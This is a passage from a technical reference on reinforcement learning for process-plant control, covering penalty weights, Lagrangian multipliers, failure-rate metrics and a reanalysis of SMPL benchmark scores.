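The experiment is also small. It compares one trained controller of each kind, so the 50 repetitions show how measurement noise affects a finished policy, not how often training succeeds. Bloor and colleagues chose the weight of 1 to count tracking and limits equally, but whether it does depends on the units of $g$. PC-Gym's example code scales concentration over a range of 0.3, so a setpoint jump from 0.85 to 0.9 adds a tracking penalty of about 0.028 in the first step. One kelvin over the limit adds 1 if $g$ is in kelvin, about 36 times as much, or 0.02 if the code divides by a 50 K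 range (calculated for this reference). Printing both terms for a few steps before reusing the weight would show how they compare.

### How the choice of weight plays out

The most systematic comparison of weights comes from a neighbouring field, home heating. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) controlled a simulated heat pump that had to keep a house within a temperature band while using little electricity. They trained SAC and DDPG with a linear penalty at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, and ran MPC with the same weights. They measured violations in kelvin-hours, so 2 K outside the band for three hours counts as 6.

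At the lowest weights, the optimal policy was never to heat the house. That left 2,390 kelvin-hours of violation in a 14-day test, an average of about 7 K outside the band (calculated for this reference). MPC began to heat at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11. Most of the change in energy use happened between 0.05 and 0.4. Above 0.4, each further reduction in violations took much more energy, about two orders of magnitude more at the highest weights.

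Readers can learn little from a single weight without knowing where it falls on such a curve, yet most published work reports only one. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of building control that found 68 reward structures with weights set by trial. For a reactor, the same sweep would mean training at perhaps six weights, each three times the last, plotting ordinary score against total violation, and choosing a weight from the plot. This takes six training runs per seed, which is practical on a plant as simple as the stirred tank.

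### Raising the weight as the critic learns

A steep penalty makes the critic's job harder, because the value it has to learn drops sharply at the limit. Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020), in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed starting with a gentle slope and steepening it during training. They had process control in mind. The procedure is short:

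1. Start with a small weight, $\mu_{\min}$.
2. Train until the critic's error falls below a set fraction of its highest value so far.
3. Multiply the weight by a constant $c$, and return to step 2.
4. Once the weight reaches $\mu_{\max}$, keep it there and train to the end.

The first test of the idea used a network that only had to fit a known curve with limits at −5 and 5. With a fixed penalty of 50 outside the limits, the network fitted the curve badly at the edges, which also made its estimates inside the limits less accurate. A linear penalty with a slope of 50 also distorted the estimates inside the limits during training. The gradually steepened penalty gave the lowest final error.

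In the control test, a vehicle had to slow down and settle near a target while staying within a range of positions and speeds. Yoo and colleagues trained 100 DQN controllers for each penalty. The changing weight started at 0.05 and doubled whenever the critic's error fell below 30% of its maximum, reaching its cap of 20 on the ninth increase. The two constant penalties used a weight of 20 throughout.

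| | Fixed | Linear | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that stayed within limits | 82 | 62 | 93 |
| Controllers that also had a low cost | 42 | 48 | 83 |
| Average cost of those controllers | 3.56 | 3.49 | 3.36 |
| Average violation of the controllers that broke limits | 0.948 | 2.051 | 0.137 |

The fixed penalty produced many controllers that were safe but performed poorly. The dynamic penalty roughly doubled the number that were safe and performed well, and its failures were mild. However, it took long training to work well, as 44 of its 83 successes appeared only in the last 500 of 2,000 training runs. The vehicle used in the tests is also a much simpler plant than a reactor. If the tests covered the whole published range of starting points, then in about one start in eight the vehicle was too fast and too close to the edge to stop in time, even at full braking (calculated for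 this reference). No penalty could have prevented those violations.

With several limits, Yoo and colleagues penalise a smooth version of the largest violation instead of the sum:

$$KS=g_{\max}+\frac{1}{\rho}\ln\sum_i e^{\rho\,(g_i-g_{\max})}$$

When one limit dominates, this nearly equals $g_{\max}$. If two quantities are equally close to their limits, it adds $\ln 2/\rho$, or about 0.014 at their setting of $\rho=50$. A plant that is 0.005 inside both limits therefore receives a small penalty although it has violated neither (calculated for this reference). This is harmless if the quantities are scaled sensibly, but a margin of 0.014 would be large for a concentration that ranges from 0 to 0.02.

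When the penalty weight changes during training, algorithms that reuse stored steps can learn from outdated rewards. A step stored early in training has a reward computed with the old, small weight, which would lead the critic to underestimate the current penalty for violations. Storing the ordinary reward and the violation separately lets the program recompute the total with the current weight.

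### Letting the violations set the weight

The dynamic penalty follows the critic's error and still needs a final weight chosen in advance. Lagrangian methods let the violations themselves determine the weight. The designer sets a budget $d$ for the expected total violation per run, $J_c$, and the learner maximises the ordinary reward subject to $J_c\le d$. After each round of training, the program updates the weight, here the Lagrange multiplier:

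$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty weight on violations, which rises while violations exceed the budget and can fall once the policy is cautious enough.

Suppose the budget is 2 kelvin-steps per run, the step size is 0.1 and the multiplier starts at zero. The third and last columns were both calculated for this reference, the third with the rule above and the last with a variant explained below.

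| Iteration | Average violation per run | Multiplier, plain rule | Multiplier, PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.0 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.3 | 1.25 |

Violations halve between the first two iterations, but the multiplier keeps rising because they are still above budget. It peaks just as violations fall below the budget. The penalty is then larger than necessary, so the policy becomes too cautious. The multiplier slowly drops, violations return, and the cycle repeats.

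A control engineer would recognise this as integral action without the other two terms of a PID controller. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed adding them in 2020. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) writes the rule out, in essence, as

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

where $\Delta=J_c-d$ is the current overrun, $I$ is the accumulated overrun, which cannot go below zero, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in violations, or zero if they fell. The last column of the table uses $K_I=0.1$ and $K_P=K_D=0.05$. The multiplier reacts faster to the first overrun and relaxes faster after the third iteration.

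Both rules can also raise the multiplier much faster than they lower it, which matters when the budget is small. Violations have no upper bound but can't be less than zero, so under the plain rule the multiplier in the example can fall by at most $0.1\times2=0.2$ per iteration. One batch of runs that averages 102 kelvin-steps raises it by 10, and it then takes at least 50 iterations, even with no violations, to return to its earlier value (calculated for this reference). A cap on the multiplier, or on the overrun that enters the update, limits the increase.

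#### Evidence of oscillation

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. It says the problem gets worse when a network learns a separate multiplier for each state, partly because the network can over-penalise safe states near dangerous ones.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) combined DQN with a multiplier to train controllers that also chose how long to wait before their next action. The best saved version of the pendulum controller had a violation rate of 7.95%, but by the end of training the rate was 43.49%, with a standard deviation of 48.55 points. A spread that wide suggests that some training runs ended up failing nearly all the time and others hardly at all. On a simulated quadrotor, the rate rose from 35.40% to 59.35%. It is therefore worth saving the policy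 at intervals and testing each saved version, because training may end when the multiplier is at a poor value.

One alternative to PID is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term with weight $\rho$. As *CSPO* explains, this term starts to act at a distance of $\lambda/\rho$ inside the limit, which is 1.5 K for a multiplier of 3 and $\rho=2$. Unlike a squared penalty alone, an augmented Lagrangian can give the exact solution at a finite weight. However, $\rho$ then controls both the correction and the growth of the multiplier, which can itself cause oscillation in deep reinforcement learning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulation. The plain and PID rules are special cases of this method. PID seems the sensible choice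 for a first attempt on a process plant, since the people involved already know how to tune it.

### Multipliers on plants

*Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a multiplier with a fixed penalty on a simulated lettuce crop. The controller set heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide every half hour for 40 days, and the violation measure combined temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. The controller with the multiplier had 18.65% less total violation and earned 2.91% more profit than PPO with a fixed penalty, and its violations were close to the budget. But it also had a different type of network and extra inputs for the time of day, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement. Training and testing used the same weather record, with perfect forecasts.

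Liebeskind and colleagues isolated the penalty better. They trained SAC and DDPG with multipliers, using a budget of zero and a cap of 100, and again with a fixed weight of 100.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing PI controller | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| MPC, weight 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.80 |
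| SAC, multiplier | 2.81 | 7.49 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.29 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.17 |
| DDPG, multiplier | 2.76 | 12.65 |

In all ten training runs the multiplier climbed to its cap and stayed there. With a budget of zero the update can never be negative, and some violation was unavoidable because a run could start outside the band and the house had no cooling. A budget of zero, the seemingly natural way to specify "no violations", therefore turns the method into a fixed weight equal to the cap after an initial climb.

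The fixed weight of 100 produced fewer violations than the multiplier, perhaps partly because of how Liebeskind and colleagues selected the training settings. For the multiplier versions, they looked for the lowest energy use among settings that violated the band no more than the existing controller did, which is a loose requirement. For the fixed weight, each kelvin-hour of violation counted heavily in the selection. Still, these results give no reason to prefer a multiplier when the aim is zero violation. A multiplier is more useful when an operator can name a tolerable amount of violation, such as 5 kelvin-hours per fortnight, but doesn't know which weight would produce it.

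Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) used *SafeOR-Gym*, a set of nine planning environments for the process industries, to test five algorithms designed for constraints, including multiplier versions of DDPG and of TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. The environments include batch scheduling and blending raw materials to a specification. Some tasks were manageable, but others exposed what Ramanujam and colleagues call fundamental limitations of current methods. Each environment returns violations as a separate number, which a multiplier method needs. PC-Gym users can build the same signal from the violation information returned at every step.

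#### What the budget limits

A budget limits the average violation per run. A policy can meet a budget of 5 kelvin-steps per run by exceeding the limit slightly in every run, or by running perfectly 99 times and accumulating 500 kelvin-steps in a single runaway. The two may be equally acceptable for a product specification, but they are not for a reactor. Bloor and colleagues write in their survey that constraints on averages are typically insufficient for most engineering systems. Defining the violation as 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other turns the budget into a limit on the failure rate, though the learner then gets no credit for making a breach smaller.

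Discounting weakens the budget further. Many implementations discount future violations as they do rewards, and Liebeskind and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 with 15-minute steps. A violation at the end of a seven-day training run then counts for about 0.1% of its size (calculated for this reference). A policy could therefore satisfy a discounted budget while exceeding the intended total many times over. Updating the multiplier from the undiscounted sum of violations in recent runs avoids this and gives operators a number they can check against the plant's records.

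## Counting failures and reading published scores

A single average can't show how often a controller fails, because a few large penalties and steady mediocre control can produce the same number. Suppose a controller earns −1 at every ordinary step in the stirred tank, and 5 of its 100 test runs fail at step 20 with a penalty of −1,000. Its average over all steps is −1.52 (calculated for this reference). A controller that never fails but earns −1.52 at every step has the same score.

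### Failures per run and failures per step

Counting failures directly avoids this, but the count needs a unit. With $M$ test runs, where run $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and violates a limit at $v_i$ of them, the two usual rates are

$$F_{\text{run}}=\frac{\text{number of runs with } v_i>0}{M},\qquad F_{\text{step}}=\frac{\sum_i v_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

The first is the per-run failure rate, and the second is the per-step violation rate. If every run lasts $T$ steps, the per-run rate is between $F_{\text{step}}$ and $T$ times $F_{\text{step}}$, capped at 100%. A controller that breaks a limit at one step in every 1,150-step penicillin batch has a per-step rate of 0.087% and a per-run rate of 100%.

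In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, the best controller that directly set the feed and cooling of a polymerisation reactor violated limits in only 1.54% of all states. However, it averaged 6.32 violations per batch, with a standard deviation of 1.97 over 50 batches. Given that mean and standard deviation, at most four of the 50 batches can have been free of violations (calculated for this reference), so at least 92% of batches broke a limit.

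The per-step rate also depends on when runs end. If a breach ends the run, a controller that always fails at step 5 has a per-step rate of 20%, and one that always fails at step 95 has a rate of about 1%, although neither ever completes a run. *MetaAct* (2026), which tests language-model agents on simulated tasks, found that this kind of survivorship affected its per-action rates in one environment, and used the share of runs with a violation as its main measure there.

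Another weakness of the per-run rate is that longer runs offer more chances to fail. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reports that the share of runs with a violation rose from 12% on single-action tasks to 60% on long ones. It also measures time spent in unsafe states. This fell with task length when divided by the number of safety-relevant events, but not when counted per run, so the paper reports both. For a continuous plant, failures per hour of operation are easier to compare across runs of different lengths.

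### SMPL's scores from 2022

SMPL's published results contain no failure rates. Zhang and colleagues report a mean reward and a standard deviation for each algorithm and plant, and the penalties affect both. The table gives the online algorithms' scores on four plants, with standard deviations in brackets. PG is a plain policy-gradient method that predates PPO and lacks its clipping. The last row gives MPC's scores for comparison.

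| Algorithm | Stirred tank (penalty −1,000) | Atropine (−100,000) | Antibodies (−100) | Beer (−200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −32.0 (180.9) | −67.4 (2,595.9) | −92.8 (137.7) | 1.07 (20.7) |
| A3C | −1,000 (0) | −50.2 (2,239.2) | −88.8 (272.9) | 0.87 (20.3) |
| ARS | −1,000 (0) | −83,333.4 (37,267.7) | not given | −200 (0) |
| IMPALA | −1,000 (0) | −100,000 (0) | −94.4 (184.2) | −1.04 (14.6) |
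| PG | −140.9 (311.5) | −102.5 (3,194.4) | −86.1 (241.8) | −1.99 (14.0) |
| SAC | −113.4 (293.4) | −16.4 (1,280.7) | −90.1 (233.4) | −1.98 (14.0) |
| DDPG | −97.6 (279.8) | −141.0 (302.8) | −95.2 (288.9) | −2.18 (15.3) |
| MPC | −0.2 (15.9) | −20.6 (339.5) | 1,322.5 (174.8) | not given |

If the mean score equals the penalty and the deviation is zero, every run failed. This happened with A3C, ARS and IMPALA on the stirred tank, IMPALA on atropine, ARS on beer, and the offline algorithm MOPO on the antibody plant, which scored −100. The online algorithms' scores on the antibody plant were within 14 points of the penalty, while MPC scored about 1,322, so almost all the averaged values must have been penalties unless ordinary steps also scored close to −100.

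Zhang and colleagues say they did only light tuning and had limited training time, and they expect careful tuning to improve the algorithms that always failed. The table records one set of training runs in 2022, which isn't enough to rule out an algorithm.

#### Which average the scores use

The other rows are harder to interpret because SMPL's reporting function prints two different averages. The first is taken over runs, counting a failed run as the penalty alone and a successful run as its mean reward per step. The second is taken over all steps from all runs. In the opening example, the average by run is −50.95 and the average by step is −1.52, a difference of a factor of 34. Zhang and colleagues don't state which one they published.

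In the beer scores, at least PG's row is averaged by step rather than by run. Suppose that every step before the deadline gives a reward of −1, that PG never finishes a batch, and that each run ends at the deadline with the −200 penalty. SMPL's shared template tests the step counter before increasing it, so a limit of 200 steps allows 201. Each run then has 200 rewards of −1 and one of −200. The average by step is −1.9900 and the standard deviation is 14.0014 (calculated for this reference), which match PG's published figures to the last digit. An average by run would be far lower.

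The step reward of −1 is an assumption, although it is also the worst that SMPL's penalty implies for this plant. If it is right, PG failed every batch, yet its score of −1.99 is only about 3 points below PPO's, the best in the column. DDPG's figures fit one penalty in every 168 steps and −1 on each of the others, which would mean that its batches failed too, many of them before the deadline.

### Recovering the failures on the atropine plant

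The atropine penalty is so large that readers can infer the number of failures from the published means and deviations. The counts below are inferences made for this reference, and Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

Suppose a share $p$ of the averaged values are penalties of size $P$, and all the others are close to zero by comparison. The mean is then about $-pP$, and the standard deviation is

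$$\sigma\approx P\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

For SAC, $\sigma/P$ is 0.0128, which gives one penalty in 6,096 values. The published mean of −16.420 supports this count, because one penalty of 100,000 spread over 6,096 values contributes −16.404. The remaining −0.016 is the average ordinary reward, so ordinary rewards are close to zero, as assumed.

A full run of *AtropineEnv* has 61 steps, although SMPL's documentation gives a limit of 60. In both QuarticGym's version and SMPL's, as in the shared template, the first step runs with the counter at 0 and the code tests the time limit before increasing the counter, which allows one extra step. For SAC, 99 full runs make 6,039 steps, and a hundredth run that failed at step 57 brings the total to 6,096. With a limit of 60 steps, 100 runs could contain at most 6,000 values, too few for SAC's 6,096.

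The same calculation works for the other algorithms:

| Algorithm | Values per penalty | Failures in 100 runs | Total steps | Average ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | no penalty | 0 | 6,100 | −141 |
| SAC | 6,096 | 1 | 6,096 | −0.016 |
| A3C | 1,993 | 3 | 5,980 | −0.03 |
| PPO | 1,483 | 4 | 5,932 | −0.01 |
| PG | 979 | 6 | 5,874 | −0.39 |
| ARS | 1.2 | 100 | 120 | −0.33 |
| IMPALA | 1 | 100 | 100 | none |

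ARS is the clearest case. Its mean of −83,333.39 and standard deviation of 37,267.68 fit exactly five penalties in every six values. If each value is a run, five of every six runs failed, and the number of test runs must be a multiple of six, which rules out round numbers such as 10, 50 and 100. If each value is a step, the figures fit 100 runs totalling 120 steps, in which every run failed, most of them at the first step.

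The totals also suggest that each value represents a step rather than a run. They differ between algorithms and fall as the number of failures rises, as they would if failures cut runs short. If each value represented a run, SAC's score would require at least 6,096 test runs and A3C's at least 5,980, and there is no obvious reason to test the two algorithms a different number of times.

A total of 100 runs is the simplest fit, but other totals are possible. Two failures in 200 runs would produce the same SAC score as one in 100, and one failure in 25 runs would fit the PPO score. The failure rates hardly change across these run counts: about 1% for SAC, 3% for A3C, 4% for PPO and 6% for PG.

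DDPG has the lowest mean reward of the five algorithms that did not fail constantly, but it apparently never failed. A single penalty among 6,100 values would have produced a standard deviation of at least 1,280, and DDPG's is 303. Ranking the algorithms by mean reward would put the only online controller without a failure below one that failed in about 6% of its runs. The offline algorithms' standard deviations on this plant are all below 53, so none of them failed in testing either.

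The ordinary rewards in the last column may not be comparable across rows. According to a comment in SMPL's code, the published atropine results multiply ordinary rewards by 100,000. If every row used that scale, SAC would have held the E-factor, the plant's ratio of waste to product, more than a thousand times closer to its steady value than MPC did. It seems more likely that the scaling differed between rows. This doesn't affect the failure counts, because the code leaves the penalty unscaled.

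However, scaling can create failures. With a factor of 100,000, an E-factor one unit from its steady value of about 13 gives a reward of −100,000, which counts as a failure because it equals the penalty. The run would then end even though the E-factor is still below its limit of 20. Some of the failures in the table may have arisen this way.

### Where the decoding breaks down

The method fails when ordinary rewards vary about as much as the penalty does. The stirred tank is such a case, because its penalty is only 1,000 and ordinary rewards can also be large and negative. QuarticGym's reward divides each squared distance from normal by the squared distance at the start of the run, so even a small drift scores very badly if the run started almost exactly at normal. The mean and deviation then give only an upper limit on the share of penalties:

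$$p\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\mu+P)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the published mean and $P$ the size of the penalty. For PPO on the stirred tank, the limit is 3.4%. If each value represents a run, at most 3.4% of runs failed. If each represents a step, a 3.4% share would mean that at least 78% of runs failed, and possibly that all of them did, at step 30 on average (calculated for this reference). But the share could also be zero, since a few ordinary rewards of around −950 would produce the same mean and deviation. PPO's score could therefore come from a controller that never fails or from one that fails in every run.

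The published stirred-tank scores can't have been computed with the reward in QuarticGym's reactor, which always lies between −1,000 and 0. With rewards in that range, PPO's mean of −32.0 allows a standard deviation of at most 175.9, but the published figure is 180.9. The MPC and PID standard deviations also exceed the maximum for their means. The reward used must sometimes have been positive or fallen below −1,000. Anyone who tries to reproduce these scores with QuarticGym's reward should expect different numbers.

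The upper limit on failed runs is still useful when the penalty is large. MPC's 10,000 recorded atropine runs, each 61 steps long, have a mean of −20.6 and a standard deviation of 339.5, so at most seven of them (0.07%) can have failed.

### How many test runs are enough

If a controller passes $n$ independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

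$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

DDPG's apparent lack of failures on the atropine plant is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%. On the polymerisation reactor, the three controllers that adjusted an operating recipe had no violations in 50 batches, so each could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%. Tests of 100 runs are common. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), for example, measures the share of 100 test runs that have a violation by default.

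The number $n$ must count runs, because steps within a run are not independent. Fifty clean runs of 60 steps contain 3,000 clean steps, but they don't justify a bound of 0.1%. The runs must also differ from one another. If a plant has no randomness and always starts from the same state, repeating the test a thousand times provides no more evidence than running it once.

Checking that a controller fails rarely enough for a real plant can take many simulated runs. One failure a year in the stirred tank is one in about 52,600 ten-minute runs, and confirming that rate takes about 157,000 runs without a failure. Those runs total nearly 16 million simulated steps, eight times the number on which Zhang and colleagues trained each online algorithm (calculated for this reference).

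Ranking algorithms also takes more runs than most tests include. SAC failed once in 100 runs on the atropine plant, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 0.03% to 5.4%. PG failed six times in 100 runs, which gives an interval of 2.2% to 12.6%. If the two algorithms had the same true failure rate, seven failures would still split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time. SAC may well be safer, but 100 runs of each algorithm are too few to establish that.

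### Searching for rare failures

Most runs in random testing take place under easy conditions. A search uses the results so far to choose starting states or disturbances under which a failure is more likely.

Suppose a controller keeps the stirred tank's temperature steady but holds the outflow 2.2% below the inflow. From the water balance, the level rises by 0.146 m over 100 steps, so the tank overflows only if it starts above 0.854 m. Starting levels are spread evenly between 0.461 and 0.857 m, so about 0.7% of runs fail. A test of 100 random runs therefore has an even chance of containing no failures (all calculated for this reference).

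The number of failures stays at zero until a search finds the first one, so it can't guide the search there. The smallest distance to a limit during each run is a better guide. A run that starts at the normal level of 0.659 m ends 0.195 m below the rim, and one that starts at 0.80 m ends 0.054 m below it. These two runs are enough to show that a higher start leaves less room, and the line through them predicts an overflow for any start above 0.854 m. A third run, started at the highest permitted level, confirms the prediction.

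That search finds the fault in three runs but doesn't measure how often it occurs. To estimate the rate, the tester can concentrate runs where failures are likely and correct for that afterwards. The highest 5% of starting levels lie above 0.837 m, and about 14% of runs that start there fail. Testing 100 runs from that band and multiplying their failure rate by 0.05 gives an overall estimate of about 0.7%. Random testing would need about 2,300 runs for the same precision. The correction is valid only if the other 95% of starts never fail, so the tester has to run some of those too.

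With several state variables and disturbances that change over time, the dangerous region is harder to find, and the tester needs an optimiser or a statistical model that predicts the smallest margin from the test conditions. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes this kind of active search for the boundary of safe operation in continuous processes, combined with a conservative certificate. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the 3/n bound applies only to random runs. A sensible test plan uses a search to find faults worth fixing, then fresh random runs to estimate the failure rate of the final controller.

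### What to report

The per-run failure rate should come first, with the number of failures and the number of runs, so that readers can calculate their own interval. SMPL users have to extract it themselves. The package's evaluation function discards the flags that each step returns, including `error_occurred`, and keeps only states, actions and rewards. Since a failed run always ends with the penalty, the rewards are enough for a count:

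```
runs = rewards_list[0]              # first algorithm
failed = [run[-1] == env.error_reward for run in runs]
failure_rate = sum(failed) / len(failed)
failure_steps = [len(run) for run, f in zip(runs, failed) if f]
```

The function also packs runs into a NumPy array before returning them. Recent versions of NumPy raise an error if the runs differ in length, so the evaluation can crash because some runs failed early. Removing the three `np.array` calls at the end of the function fixes this.

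The rewards don't show why a run failed, so the user also has to record what triggered each failure and report a separate count for each trigger.

#### When the first breach happened

The time of the first breach helps locate the problem. Failures at the first step suggest a fault in the units, scaling or starting state, while failures near the end suggest a slow drift. *MetaAct* plots how far into each run the first breach occurs, which requires recording only one extra number per run.

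The test itself can also cause breaches at the start of a run. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Safe-Control-Gym, a package of simulated carts and quadrotors, silently replaced the user's starting ranges for the quadrotor with its own defaults. As a result, about a third of runs with the two-dimensional quadrotor, and two thirds with the three-dimensional one, started outside an angle limit. One default flight path also broke the speed limit at 41% of its points, so a controller that followed it perfectly would break it too. On a chemical plant, the equivalent checks are whether every starting state is within the limits and recoverable, and whether every setpoint can be reached without a violation.

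#### How large the breach was and how long it lasted

If the limit is 1 m, a failure count records a level of 1.001 m the same way as a tank that has overflowed for a minute. Reporting the largest excess and the total time outside each limit shows the difference, provided the software stores raw states rather than clipped ones.

The minimum duration can change the results considerably. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Among 15 controllers that completed more than 90% of their tasks, 18–28% of runs counted as unsafe when a single step above 200 newtons broke the force limit. When the force had to stay above 200 newtons for at least two steps in a row, the range fell to 10–22%. Either rule is acceptable, but readers need to know which one applies before they can compare the figures with those from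 other studies.

#### Successful and failed runs separately

Reports should give the tracking score of successful runs separately from the failure rate, so that neither can hide the other. But scoring only successful runs favours a controller that fails from every difficult starting state, because only its easy runs count. Comparing controllers only on the starting states from which all of them succeeded corrects for this. SMPL's evaluation function already gives each algorithm the same list of starting states, except on plants that don't accept one, such as the penicillin plant.

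Splitting the results by outcome can also expose errors in the scoring code. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) rescored the same recorded robot runs with two versions of a safety benchmark's evaluator. The table gives the mean safety cost per run, where a higher cost means less safe behaviour. The last column, calculated for this reference, is the average over all runs.

| Evaluator | Controller | Successful runs | Failed runs | All runs |
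|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | π0 | 7.08 | 0.34 | 6.36 |
| Released version | SmolVLA | 10.23 | 0.37 | 3.92 |
| Current version | π0 | 0.39 | 6.96 | 1.08 |
| Current version | SmolVLA | 0.36 | 23.71 | 15.30 |

Under the released version, successful runs appeared far more dangerous than failed ones. Nearly all of the successful runs' cost came from one term meant to register falls, and that term was zero in every group of failed runs. SmolVLA succeeded less often, so it collected less of this cost and appeared safer overall. The current version reverses the ranking. Splitting the results by outcome makes the problem obvious, but the overall averages alone would not have revealed it.

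#### Reward and violations in separate columns

Among benchmarks for the process industries, SafeOR-Gym relies least on a single score. Ramanujam and colleagues report average reward and average violation cost separately, warning that one combined number can obscure the trade-off between them. They identify the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both measures. The multiplier version of TRPO was in that group in seven environments, more than any other algorithm.

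Their violation cost still doesn't measure how often runs fail. They count an algorithm as feasible if its average cost is below 25. In the production-scheduling environment, that cost is the number of broken inventory limits plus the size of the corrections made to the controller's actions, so an algorithm counted as feasible may have broken limits in every run. The averages come from ten test runs, but most of the environments have no randomness, so the ten runs are closer to one test repeated than to ten separate tests.

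#### Several training runs

All the failure rates so far describe one trained controller. Someone who plans to train their own needs to know how often training produces an acceptable one. Estimating that requires several training runs with different random seeds, and a failure rate for each resulting controller. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous controller, there is a 59% chance that five runs will produce none.

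Unusually, the polymerisation study reports how many of its controllers failed. It covered 288 direct controllers, trained with different algorithms, settings and objectives. Only 58 of them finished all 50 test batches within five hours each, and only two of those 58 violated limits in less than 5% of states. The controller with a rate of 1.54% was the best of the 288. Without those counts, a reader could easily have taken 1.54% for a typical result.

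Violations during training also matter if any training takes place on a real plant. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning under constraints, adds up how far each method exceeds its violation budget over all of training. P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO, learned faster than both multiplier methods on five of eight tasks, but it also had the highest total violation on all except one task. Its results at the end of training would not have shown this.

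## Why some algorithms break the limits again and again

In six of SMPL's published results from 2022, an algorithm failed in every test run: A3C, ARS and IMPALA on the stirred tank, IMPALA on atropine, ARS on beer, and MOPO on antibodies. Even a badly tuned controller would normally get through a few easy runs, so the code around the controller is the first thing to check.

Zhang and colleagues offer four explanations for the weak results of reinforcement learning on their plants, but they ran no experiment to isolate any of them. They tuned the online algorithms only lightly, with a limited training budget. They also believe that exploration in SMPL is hard in general, and they saw algorithms exploit the simulators. Finally, they suspect that DDPG and SAC overestimated the value of some actions, citing a 2019 paper by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, *Off-policy deep reinforcement learning without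 exploration*.

Simulator exploitation is a poor explanation for the six cases. An algorithm that exploits a simulator should score unusually well, but the algorithms in these cases received the failure penalty every time. The other three explanations are possible but too general to help a user decide what to fix.

### What the first step rules out

The atropine and beer scores appear to be averages over all steps. If the tank and antibody scores are too, then in the six cases where the mean equals the penalty and the deviation is zero, every step received the penalty, so every run ended at its first step.

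On the stirred tank, bad control can't break a limit in the first step if both actions are in range. The temperature starts no higher than 66.8 °C and rises by at most about 6 °C in that step, while the level starts between 0.46 and 0.86 m and moves by less than 0.07 m (calculated for this reference). The remaining possible causes are an action outside its range, an error in the simulator, and a fault in the code that connects the controller to the simulator. If Zhang and colleagues averaged the tank scores by run instead, the failures could have come at any step.

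The case is stronger for ARS on beer, where it almost certainly sent a temperature outside the permitted range or a value that wasn't a number. SMPL's beer plant starts with at most 143 g/L of sugar, below the limit of 150, and fermentation only consumes sugar. Every other quantity starts far below its upper limit, so no permitted temperature could end such a batch within an hour.

A3C and IMPALA can also do better than their tank scores suggest. The beer plant gives 200 points for a finished batch, −200 for a failed one and −1 for every other step. With those rewards, A3C's published mean and deviation are consistent with finishing 95 batches in 100, and IMPALA's with finishing 48 (calculated for this reference). The cause of A3C's poor tank score was specific to that plant or its settings.

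All six online algorithms with a score on the antibody plant failed there. SMPL's code offers three rewards for this plant. The default is never positive, so MPC's mean of 1,322 must come from one of the other two, which grow with antibody output and shouldn't fall below zero. In that case, for every online algorithm, at least 86% of the averaged values were penalties, and if the values were averaged over steps, runs lasted less than 1.2 steps on average (calculated for this reference). Each step lasts an hour, so a single extreme action might empty a vessel or stop the solver.

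### Outputs without bounds

The last layer of a neural network can output any number. Some algorithms squash the result into the allowed range. Others sample the action from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, and rely on other code to clip it. Under SMPL's strict action test, a single unclipped action outside the range ends the run.

An untrained policy often centres the bell curve on the middle of the range, with a standard deviation of half the range. Each action then has a 68% chance of being valid, and all of them must be valid at once. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the effect without clipping.

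| Plant | Actions | Chance that the first step is valid | Average steps before an invalid action ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 1 | 68% | 3.2 |
| Stirred tank | 2 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Atropine | 4 | 22% | 1.3 |
| Penicillin | 6 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Antibodies | 9 | 3% | 1.0 |

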